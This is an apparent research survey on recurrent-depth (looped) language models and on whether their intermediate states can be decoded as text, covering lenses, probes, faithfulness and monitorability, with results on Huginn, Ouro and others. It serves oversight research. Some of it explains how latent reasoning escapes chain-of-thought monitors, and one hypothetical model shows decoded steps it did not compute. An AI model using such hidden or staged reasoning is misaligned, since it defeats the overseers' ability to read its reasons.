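# Training Recurrent-Depth Language Models to Keep Their Intermediate States Readable as Text

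## How recurrent-depth models compute and what makes a state readable

A recurrent-depth language model, or looped model, runs its data through the same block of layers several times before it emits each token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary language model uses each layer once per token. Between passes, a recurrent-depth model holds its partial results as long vectors of numbers, which people can't understand until they are translated into words. Training for readability shapes the model so that this translation works, preferably without making the model perform worse.

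Developers loop models mainly for efficiency. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped models built to get more computation out of a fixed number of stored weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model called Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They add that such a model learns from ordinary text, without specially written demonstrations of reasoning. It also needs less memory than a model that reasons at length in words, and whoever runs it can increase its computation by raising the number of passes. They also hope it will capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial or physical intuition.

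Many models today write out a chain of thought, meaning reasoning in text before the answer, and overseers rely on it. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Safety researchers worry that a model that can work out more internally has less need to write down its steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) connects this concern with speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already called for research on hybrid designs that compute in latent vectors while keeping some of the reasoning visible.

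### From a token to a prediction

An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, starts by looking up a token embedding for each token of its input: a vector of $d$ numbers that represents that token, with $d$ often in the thousands. A stack of layers then changes the vector at every position. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. In the common design a layer adds its result to the vector it received,

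$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer contributes. After the last layer comes a normalization, which rescales the vector, and then the language head, a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by $W$ gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

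$$p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i)\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector at position $i$. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and starts again.

Without looping, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can compute before producing a token. To compute a longer chain, the model has to write a token, which an observer can read, and take it back as input. Looping allows more steps per token, which raises the model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent computation that never passes through readable text.

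### Repeating the block

Write $\mathcal{M}$ for a stack of $L$ layers, $\mathrm{emb}$ for the embedding lookup and $\mathrm{lmhead}$ for the language head. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, a model that loops the whole stack $T$ times computes

$$F^{(T)} = \mathrm{lmhead} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}}_{T\ \text{times}} \circ\, \mathrm{emb},$$

where the small circle means "apply the function on the right first". With $T = 1$ this is an ordinary transformer. Each application of $\mathcal{M}$ is one iteration, and every iteration uses the same weights, so a larger $T$ adds computation without adding parameters. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers and loops them four times, which comes to 192 layer applications. If only some of the layers repeat, Wang and colleagues count the effective depth as $L_{\text{fixed}} + T L_{\text{loop}}$, the layers outside the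 loop plus $T$ times the layers inside it.

Huginn is a model of this partial kind. Geiping and colleagues divide it into a prelude $P$, which turns the input tokens into vectors, a core $R$, which repeats, and a coda $C$, which turns the last state into a prediction and contains the language head:

$$
\begin{aligned}
e &= P(x) \\
s_0 &\sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) \\
s_t &= R(e, s_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T \\
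p &= C(s_T)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, the loop starts from random noise. Huginn has eight stored layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. Only the core layers repeat, so 32 iterations take $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layer applications.

A latent state is the vector that a recurrent-depth model holds at one token position after an iteration. Each iteration updates the states at all positions together. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Horizon* that an iteration therefore need not correspond to one step of the problem. Given a three-step question, a model that runs three iterations might perform one step in each, perform all three in the first, or compute something that doesn't resemble the textbook steps.

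Looped models also differ in how often the prompt enters. Liang and colleagues cover the possibilities with a single equation,

$$h^{(t+1)} = B\big(\Phi(h^{(t)}, e)\big),$$

in which $B$ is the repeated block, $e$ the embedded prompt and $\Phi$ the rule for combining the prompt with the current state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, supply convenient names for the two main cases. In a carry loop, such as Ouro, the embedded prompt is the starting state and $\Phi(h, e) = h$ from then on, so that after the first iteration the prompt survives only in whatever the states have kept of it. In a re-read loop, such as Huginn, the model receives $e$ afresh at every iteration. The simplest way to do this is addition, $\Phi(h, e) = h + e$. Huginn instead joins the two vectors end to end and uses a learned matrix to bring the result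 back to the normal width.

Geiping and colleagues justify re-reading by analogy with gradient descent, which minimizes a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Every step has to use the data that define the function. If the data were used only at the start, the end point would depend on where the procedure began. The choice also affects how readable the states are. A carry loop has to store the prompt's content alongside any partial results, so a decoder has to interpret a mixture of the two, while a re-read loop has less need to keep the prompt in its state.

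### Looping over depth and feeding a vector forward

Much of the work on readable latent reasoning began with another kind of recurrence. In *Coconut*, short for "chain of continuous thought", Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, take an ordinary transformer and run its full stack once. They then place the final vector at position $i$ into the input at position $i+1$, where a token embedding would normally go. While the model works in this mode, its input sequence looks like

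$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,],$$

real embeddings followed by the model's own output vectors. Each of these "continuous thoughts" lengthens the sequence by one position, and attention can still reach the earlier ones. A recurrent-depth model stays at the same position, replaces its state $T$ times, emits a token, and does the same at the next position.

The difference matters when a developer adapts a training method from one design to the other. Each continuous thought has its own position, so a developer who wants the second thought to represent the second written reasoning step can apply that requirement at the second thought's position. A recurrent-depth model that emits $n$ tokens passes through $nT$ states, and the developer must choose which position and iteration should represent the written step. The designs also differ in where the vector re-enters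 the model. A continuous thought replaces a token embedding, so it is natural to require that it resemble one. The same is true of a carry loop that repeats the whole stack, because its output returns to the layer that first received the embeddings. Huginn's core takes a state joined with a prompt vector, so there is less reason to require that its states resemble token embeddings.

Hao and colleagues use a training loss that skips the latent positions, so their model's thoughts are trained only to help predict the text that follows. One can still apply the language head to a thought and look at the resulting probabilities, but the training was not designed to make thoughts readable, and nothing in the loss requires those probabilities to be meaningful.

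### The logit lens and the tuned lens

One simple way to read an intermediate vector is to apply the model's own output machinery to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it through the additive form of the layers. Starting from the vector $h_\ell$, an ordinary transformer's final logits are

$$W\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big),$$

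the current vector plus everything that the remaining layers will add. The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

The lens in effect shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing. It needs no training, but it works only to the extent that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as final ones. A model could rotate its vectors in an early layer and rotate them back in a late one. Its predictions would not change, but the lens would return nonsense for the layers in between.

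The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned map, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The offset approximates the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix accounts for the change of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and fit the map so that the lens's output matches the model's final output, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions). They use the model's own prediction as the target, instead of the correct answer, so that the map isn't trained to learn facts the model lacks. But because the loss is lowest when the lens shows the final prediction as early as possible, the lens can fail to show an intermediate sum that the state contains.

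In a recurrent-depth model, every iteration ends at the same point in the network, immediately before the language head or the coda. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that reading an iteration there involves no approximation, unlike applying a logit lens to a middle layer of an ordinary transformer. That seems right about the location, but the head may not have been trained on states from such early iterations. Ouro's developers apply a training loss to the head's output after every iteration. Huginn's developers vary the number of iterations at random during training, so its coda has processed states from many depths. By contrast, a head that has only received the output of a fourth iteration has not been trained to read the output of the first.

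Huginn's layout also allows two different readings of one vector. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, use the plain logit lens on the output of each layer and set beside it a "coda lens", which sends the vector through the two coda layers before the head:

$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s) = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C'(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big),$$

with $C'$ for the coda layers without the head. The coda lens is the more powerful decoder, and for that reason the harder one to interpret, because two further layers of computation stand between the state and the words.

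### Decodable, faithful, monitorable

A latent state is decodable if a specified decoder recovers meaningful text from it. The definition must specify the decoder because the same vector may yield a number under the coda lens and gibberish under the logit lens.

Decoded text is faithful if it describes what the model's later computation depends on. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides this requirement into two parts. The model's internal activity must encode the content, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. A decoder alone can provide evidence only for the first part.

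Suppose two looped models are given the question "What is (9 + 8) × 2 − 4?", a slightly longer version of the arithmetic that Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on. Each model runs three iterations, and every number is a single token. At the last position of the question, the language head in both models gives 17 after the first iteration, 34 after the second and 30 after the third. The models differ internally, even though these readings look like a worked solution in both.

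| After iteration | Decoded token | Model A computes onward from | Model B computes onward from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 18 and 16 |
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 14 and 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 30, the answer | 30, the answer |

Model A adds, doubles and subtracts, as the text suggests. Model B doubles the 9 and the 8 separately, subtracts 4 from the first product, and adds the result to the second. It keeps those numbers in parts of the state that the language head barely responds to. Its state also contains 17 and 34, which a decoder recovers without error, but no later step uses them. Training could plausibly produce such a model, because a loss that rewards the head for showing 17 after the first iteration makes 17 appear but does not require the second iteration to use it.

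An intervention can distinguish the two models. If an experimenter edits the state after iteration 1 so that the part encoding 17 encodes 14 instead, and changes nothing else, model A answers 24 while model B still answers 30. The edit has to be this narrow because swapping in the entire state from a run on (9 + 5) × 2 − 4 would also change model B's hidden 16 to 10, and both models would answer 24. That result would show that the state affects the answer, but would give little evidence about whether the decoded word does.

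Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish the value a state represents from its "computational status", meaning whether the next iteration can still use the value in its current form. A number can remain readable even when the next iteration can no longer use it.

Their analysis also explains why an expected step may be missing. Let $G$ be all the operations that remain after some partial result. If $G(u) = G(v)$, the model doesn't need to distinguish $u$ from $v$. For example, suppose a model is asked only whether (9 + 8) × 2 − 4 is even. The answer is yes whatever whole number the bracket equals, because doubling it and subtracting 4 always gives an even number. The model can therefore answer correctly without representing 17 anywhere, so a decoder that doesn't find 17 has not necessarily failed.

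A model is monitorable if an observer can detect the reasons for its output from the available text. Li and colleagues make this testable by asking whether a given monitor identifies a target behavior better than a baseline on unseen cases. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, and an expert may be able to monitor a model that a lightweight classifier cannot. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the output required). The paper treats faithfulness as a separate matter. People who oversee AI agents often use the word "monitorable" more broadly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing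 something undesirable, and the evidence may include its actions.

Suppose the prompt also says that the user is fairly sure the answer is 30. A third model copies the 30 from the prompt at its first iteration, but its states still decode to 17, 34 and 30 because its developers trained the head to show those steps. An observer with only the decoded text would conclude that the model did the arithmetic. Model A has a milder problem. Its three numbers are faithful, but someone who sees them without the question could not tell which operations connect them.

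## What can be read from the iterations of existing models

Huginn and Ouro are the looped models that researchers have studied most. Neither was trained to show intermediate steps in words. Ouro was trained with a loss after every iteration, which makes its state after each one directly decodable, but the target was always the next token of the text. Readability training has to improve on what researchers have managed to read from these two models and a few others.

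### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

Lu and colleagues looked for something like a written chain of thought inside Huginn. They gave it 2,000 arithmetic problems, each with two operations on three one-digit numbers. They used a system message and four examples with bare answers to make the model return only the result, so it had to do any intermediate step in its latent states. With 16 iterations, Huginn solved 19% of the problems. Lu and colleagues kept 67 correctly solved problems in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1.

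At each iteration, Lu and colleagues decoded the state at the last position, ranked the vocabulary by score and recorded the ranks of 6, 7 and, for comparison, the word "the". If the model multiplied in one iteration and added in a later one, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. Instead, both rose together in the first few iterations, with 7 mostly ahead. In most examples, the two digits swapped places around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

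This is evidence against one step per iteration, but it doesn't rule out intermediate results. The ranks come from a single layer's output in each iteration, so if Huginn multiplied and added within the four layers of one iteration, both digits would appear at once. Sixteen iterations may also be too few for harder sums. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, followed Huginn through 32 iterations on 732 + 359 and found that the decoded third digit of the answer changed from a wrong 0 to a correct 9 between iterations 22 and 23. This is only one digit in one sum, and it shows the model correcting an answer rather than passing through an intermediate result.

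Accuracy gives a rougher check. If Huginn did much of its multi-step reasoning in its latent states, extra iterations should help it when it can't write out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.11% at 4 iterations to 4.93% at 32, with no further gain up to 256. With written reasoning, it was 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under more flexible scoring. Extra iterations added less than two percentage points, while writing added about twenty or more. An overseer of Huginn would lose little by reading only its text, though this may reflect Huginn's limited ability more than a general property of looped models.

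### Why the layer and the lens matter

Lu and colleagues had to choose which layer to read because each of their two lenses gave different kinds of tokens at different layers. For the output of Huginn's fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. For the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output differs because it feeds both the next iteration and, after the last iteration, the coda.

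Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a different pattern on eight chat prompts. The logit lens gave the model's actual next token its highest probability at the fourth core layer, whose output had looked like gibberish on arithmetic. The probabilities were low, at most about 4.5%, but well above chance. The two experiments used different prompts and measures, and neither shows why the results differ. Picking a layer on one kind of question and relying on it for another would be risky.

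Some difference between layers is to be expected, though, even in a loop that has stopped changing. Suppose the repeated block consists of layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ and has reached a fixed point, a state $x$ that a full iteration returns unchanged:

$$x = B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(x))\cdots).$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that the vector $B_1(x)$ also comes back unchanged after one trip around the layers, starting from $B_2$. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and these vectors need not resemble each other. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found this behavior in the looped models Huginn and Parcae, and in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one. The distance between each layer's state and the same layer's state at the 128th iteration shrank quickly. Once it has converged, the state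 still changes from layer to layer, but it repeats the same sequence in every iteration.

This means that a reader can compare the third layer's states across iterations, but comparing them with the fourth layer's states mixes two different kinds of vector. Once the circuit repeats, further iterations produce the same vectors, so no decoder will get anything new from them.

Blayney and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, by contrast, keeps drifting and never reaches a fixed point. Within its trained depth of four iterations, each iteration still resembles a complete pass through an ordinary model, with the next-token prediction forming toward the end. The early layers of the next iteration then partly undo this by moving the state out of the form that the language head can decode, so accuracy under the logit lens falls and recovers within each later iteration. Wang and Reid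 found that in the larger Ouro, the top decoded token matched the model's output 1–7% of the time in the middle of an iteration, compared with 64–71% at the ends of iterations.

Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's attention behavior past four iterations differs from its behavior during training, while the converted Llama keeps repeating its cycle. A decoder that works on Ouro's fourth iteration may therefore fail on its tenth.

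### Reading ahead with a Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid used a lens meant for states that aren't yet in the language head's format. A Jacobian records how much each component of one vector changes when each component of another changes slightly. For a state $h_v$ at some point $v$ in the computation and a later target state $h_t$, they averaged it over 1,000 text samples:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_v(h_v) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_v h_v).$$

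The Jacobian lens applies a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers on the state, and the language head then decodes the result. Unlike a tuned lens, it derives this matrix from how the model responds to small changes, so its failures can reveal something about how the model passes information along.

The lens recovered one clear intermediate result. Wang and Reid gave Ouro the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...". In the middle layers of the first iteration, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second iteration it showed "Italy", although Ouro had not been trained to name the country at that point, and "Italy" remained readable in the third and fourth.

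Wang and Reid could only see this by fitting a separate lens to each iteration, with that iteration's end as the target. Their first lens, aimed at the end of the fourth iteration, showed punctuation throughout the first three, which wrongly suggested that they were empty. "Italy" was present in the middle of both the second and the third iteration, yet a linear map from one to the other lost it. Wang and Reid attribute the loss to the boundary between iterations, where Ouro converts its results into a form suited to the language head and the next iteration re-encodes them in a way that an averaged linear map can't reproduce.

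In Huginn, the Jacobian lens works over a distance of about two iterations, so it took several lenses to show that a word stayed in the model's states. When the model was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was in its states from the second or third iteration onward. A lens aimed at the end of iteration 4 found the word at iterations 2 and 3, and one aimed at iteration 8 found it at iteration 7.

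Huginn seems to preserve the word by recomputing it from the prompt, which re-enters at every iteration, rather than by storing it. When Wang and Reid removed the prompt's input from the eighth iteration onward, the median rank of the hidden answers they were tracking worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. "Tokyo" at iteration 12 is therefore mostly recomputed, and decoding it again at iteration 13 adds little.

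The Jacobian lens also misses content that isn't affecting the next token, and better fitting won't fix this, because the lens measures a state's influence on the target. When Wang and Reid asked the models to think of an absent concept, the lens ranked that concept no higher than unrelated ones. It can't distinguish a model that isn't holding the concept from one that is holding it for later. This is a problem for an overseer, who would want to find plans that the model will act on several sentences later.

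### When the next token settles

At the end of an iteration the model's own output layers can take the place of a fitted lens. Olszowiec and colleagues, at Samsung, used them to read eight released models and recorded when the top token stopped changing. If $a_t$ is the top token after iteration $t$ and $T$ is the last iteration, the decision iteration is

$$t_{\mathrm{dec}} = \min\{\,t : a_{t'} = a_T \text{ for every } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\,\}.$$

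They also tested which iteration best predicts the next token, using the tokens of the prompt, where the correct next token is known. The settled shares below are averages over four sets of questions. The "best iteration" column gives the most accurate iteration on each of five sets of prompts, in this order: competition mathematics, GSM8K, simple arithmetic, a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and questions about a passage.

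| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens settled at iteration 1 | Best iteration on each prompt set | Prompt accuracy, first and last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.534, 0.580 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 1, 5, 1, 1, 5 | 0.484, 0.463 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.561, 0.602 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 2, 2, 1, 1, 4 | 0.476, 0.452 |
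| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 12, 7, 2, 2, 6 | 0.240, 0.420 |
| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 8, 6, 2, 8, 7 | 0.368, 0.402 |
| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 16, 16, 8, 11, 16 | 0.454, 0.620 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 7, 4, 2, 5, 6 | 0.437, 0.453 |

In six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens had settled after one iteration. In LoopUS, a looped conversion of the Qwen3 model, 33% had settled after the first iteration and 96% after the second. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, taking 8 to 11 iterations to reach 90%. Its accuracy levels off at about the same point, with 95% of the improvement on prompt tokens achieved by iterations 8 to 10.

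However, the amount of computation in one iteration varies between models. One iteration of Ouro-2.6B runs through 48 layers, while Huginn makes its first prediction after eight, counting the prelude and coda. Huginn therefore seems slow partly because the measurement begins earlier in its computation. This can't be the whole explanation, because LoopUS has 28 layers and also settled just a third of its tokens at first.

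The best iteration depends on the model family. The base Ouro models peak at the third or fourth iteration and get slightly worse over the two iterations that Olszowiec and colleagues added beyond the trained depth. Huginn improves and then levels off. In LoopUS, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, a looped conversion of the OLMo-2 model, accuracy barely changes after the first few iterations, so it matters little which one is best.

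The "Thinking" versions of Ouro, which had further training on reasoning, mostly do worse with more iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues summarize them as best at the first iteration and worse with each one after it, but their detailed results are more mixed. The smaller Thinking model is most accurate at the fifth iteration on two of the five prompt sets, and the larger one is most accurate at the fourth on one set. Overall, later iterations turned more prompt tokens from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by 9.1% to 7.0% in the smaller model and 6.3% to 3.9% in the larger. Both models also became more overconfident.

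Part of this damage may come from running six iterations in models trained on four. Reasoning training also teaches a model to produce solutions, so its later iterations may have become better at solving a question and worse at predicting its wording. The result still matters for reading the states, because it shows that the last iteration doesn't always give the most accurate prediction. Wang and Reid repeated their analysis on the larger Thinking model and found that their per-iteration lenses worked much as before, so the tuning seems to have changed what the iterations predict but not where a lens can read them.

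### What an early-settled token says about hidden reasoning

When a token settles at the first iteration, an observer can tell that later iterations didn't change the model's choice of that word. In the six early-deciding models, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the decision, mostly as the chosen token's lead widened. This suggests that much of the looping increases the model's confidence in a choice it has already made. Harder problems generally didn't lead to more changes in the top token. From the easiest to the hardest level of competition mathematics, the number of changes per token rose or fell by less than 0.08. Only Huginn on arithmetic showed a clear effect, going from 1.3 changes per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit ones.

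The average weights every token equally, so a comma that settles at once counts as much as the digit the answer depends on. Most tokens in a written solution follow easily from the text before them. Even if a model did all its difficult hidden work on one token in ten, close to 90% of tokens could still settle early.

Early settling also does not show that little reasoning came before it. Ouro's first iteration is as deep as a complete ordinary model, and ordinary models can do a good deal in one pass. *MicroLens* (2026) gave chat models step-by-step prompts and decoded their internal states before they had written any reasoning. It reports that the correct answer was already the top decoded word for 89–92% of questions that required looking up a fact and 39–63% of questions that required several steps. If a looped model also reaches the answer within its first iteration, an observer who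 reads only the ends of iterations will see the answer and none of the steps.

The top token is also a very small part of the state. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model relies on later may never rank first. In Ouro, the answer can also look settled in one place but not in another. For 47 + 38, Wang and Reid found "eighty" at the end of the second iteration, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

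Iterations after a token has settled may still affect the rest of the answer, because they keep updating the state at that position and later tokens can attend to it. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every loop to its end, so they don't know what would happen if the model stopped at the decision iteration and wrote the rest of its answer from those less refined states.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, followed Huginn through 32 iterations on 128 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. By iteration 16, its answers to 108 questions already matched its final ones, and 68 of those answers were wrong. Between the fourth iteration and the last, the model changed 24 answers from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. Without the answer key, an observer would find it hard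 to tell a correction from a switch between wrong answers.

### What the states contain and what the model says

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's states to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, can find information that the top token doesn't show. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes on the states of a reasoning-tuned Ouro to pick the best of several finished answers. At the eighth layer, the probe chose correctly 40% of the time in the first iteration, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% for random choice. Information about the quality of an answer thus becomes easier to read after most next tokens have settled.

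Kirin also read the states over the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning on logic puzzles, before Ouro had stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read only the visible tokens did about as well, so the visible text already contained much of this information. The experiments don't show that Ouro itself uses what the probe finds.

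In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether looping helps a model report what its states contain, hoping that repeatedly processing those states would make it better at this. Using four Ouro models, they compared two ways of judging whether an answer was safe or a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. They either asked the model or trained a linear probe on its states four fifths of the way through the layers. They repeated both tests with one to eight iterations.

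The gap between the probe and the model's stated verdicts narrowed as the number of iterations rose, partly because the verdicts generally improved and partly because the probe slowly got worse. This is a net loss for oversight, since the states become less informative to an outside reader even as the model's own reports improve.

This decline does not necessarily contradict the improvement that Kirin found, because the two experiments measured different things. Kirin read an early layer at successive iterations of four-iteration runs. Chen and colleagues varied the total number of iterations and read a much later layer. They also went up to twice Ouro's trained depth, where Blayney and colleagues found that its behavior drifts. A probe may well get worse there for reasons that have little to do with looping itself.

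Chen and colleagues then computed a vector for each of 50 concepts, added it to the model's states during a chosen iteration, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The models could name the concept only when its vector was added during the final iteration. This may be because, as in Wang and Reid's account of Ouro, each iteration rebuilds its content from the state it receives, so a concept added early may not survive to the end. An overseer would then learn little about what a model's earlier iterations contained by asking it about its own thoughts.

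## Training a language head on every iteration

Ouro's method is the simplest way to train for readability, since it needs no special data or new decoder. It applies a training loss to the language head's output after every iteration. Developers mostly use it so that a model can stop looping early. A model can stop after its second iteration, for example, only if the head can turn the second state into a usable prediction, and an overseer can read that prediction even if the model keeps looping.

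### The per-iteration loss

In ordinary training, the loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A recurrent-depth model has $T$ states at each position, so a developer can compute $T$ such losses. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, $h_i^{(t)}$ is the latent state at position $i$ after iteration $t$, and the loss of that iteration is

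$$\ell_i^{(t)} = -\log p^{(t)}(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(t)})\big).$$

A final-only loss uses $\ell_i^{(T)}$ and ignores the rest. The per-iteration loss in its uniform form is the plain average,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_i^{(t)},$$

which training then averages over all positions.

Ouro learns the weights instead. After each iteration, a small extra layer called the exit gate computes $\lambda_t$, the probability that the model should stop now, given that it hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping exactly at iteration $t$ is then

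$$q_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad q_T = \prod_{j<T}(1-\lambda_j),$$

and Ouro's objective weights each iteration's loss by this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ouro}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, \ell_i^{(t)} - \beta H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t \log q_t.$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the exit distribution. It is zero when all the probability falls on one iteration and largest when every iteration has an equal share. Without this term, the weights would collapse onto the last iteration. Later iterations usually predict better, so training shifts weight toward them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts still more weight to them. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 at first and later lowered it to 0.05. A larger $\beta$ brings Ouro's loss closer to the uniform average.

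Zhu and colleagues began with eight iterations but cut them to four after the loss became unstable. They attribute the instability to gradients passing backward through so many iterations. In the last stage of training, they froze the language model and trained only the gate, which changes when the model stops but not what its states decode to.

### One training step

Suppose a training text contains "Paris is the capital of France", and the model runs four iterations, processing all positions together. At the position of "of", the language head gives "France" a probability of 0.2 after the first iteration, then 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 after the next three. These numbers are invented for illustration.

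| Iteration | Probability of "France" | Loss | Uniform weight | Gate output $\lambda_t$ | Learned weight $q_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | none | 0.315 |

The uniform loss is 0.69. With the learned weights the sum is 0.49, and subtracting the entropy term with $\beta = 0.05$ brings it to 0.42.

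The training program then works backward to find how each number in the model should change. For a single iteration's loss, the gradient with respect to the normalized state has a simple form:

$$\sum_{v} p^{(t)}_v\, W_v - W_{\text{France}},$$

where $W_v$ is the row of the language head for token $v$. A step against this gradient moves the state toward the row for "France" and away from the rows of tokens that the head rated too highly. Repeated over billions of positions, this makes the state after every iteration decodable by the head.

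The first state also affects the three later losses, because later iterations build on it. Its full gradient, with weights $w_t$ that are either uniform or learned, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{(1)}} = \underbrace{w_1 \frac{\partial \ell^{(1)}}{\partial h^{(1)}}}_{\text{through the head}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t \frac{\partial \ell^{(t)}}{\partial h^{(1)}}}_{\text{through later iterations}}.$$

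Only the part of a state's gradient that comes directly through the head trains the state to be readable. The rest trains it to help later iterations, whether or not it is readable. With a final-only loss, every state except the last loses the direct part. In the example, the learned weights give the first iteration a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.25, so its state gets 2.5 times less direct training.

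### How the weights decide which states become readable

These weights can greatly change how many iterations a model needs. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small models with six iterations on arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, with all results taken modulo 23. They compared learned gates with fixed weights, either uniform or falling geometrically so that the first iteration got 30% of the weight, the second 21%, and so on. Models trained with uniform weights needed all six iterations to reach 98% accuracy, while those trained with geometric weights needed three or four.

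The gates did worse, and those trained with a preference for the same geometric weights never reached 98%. One such model was only 76% accurate after all six iterations, compared with 100% for a model with fixed weights. To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze a gate-trained model and fitted a new gate to its states. This didn't help, so the problem was in the states that the learned weighting had produced. In a model trained this way, the early states may be hard to read simply because the gate gave them little weight.

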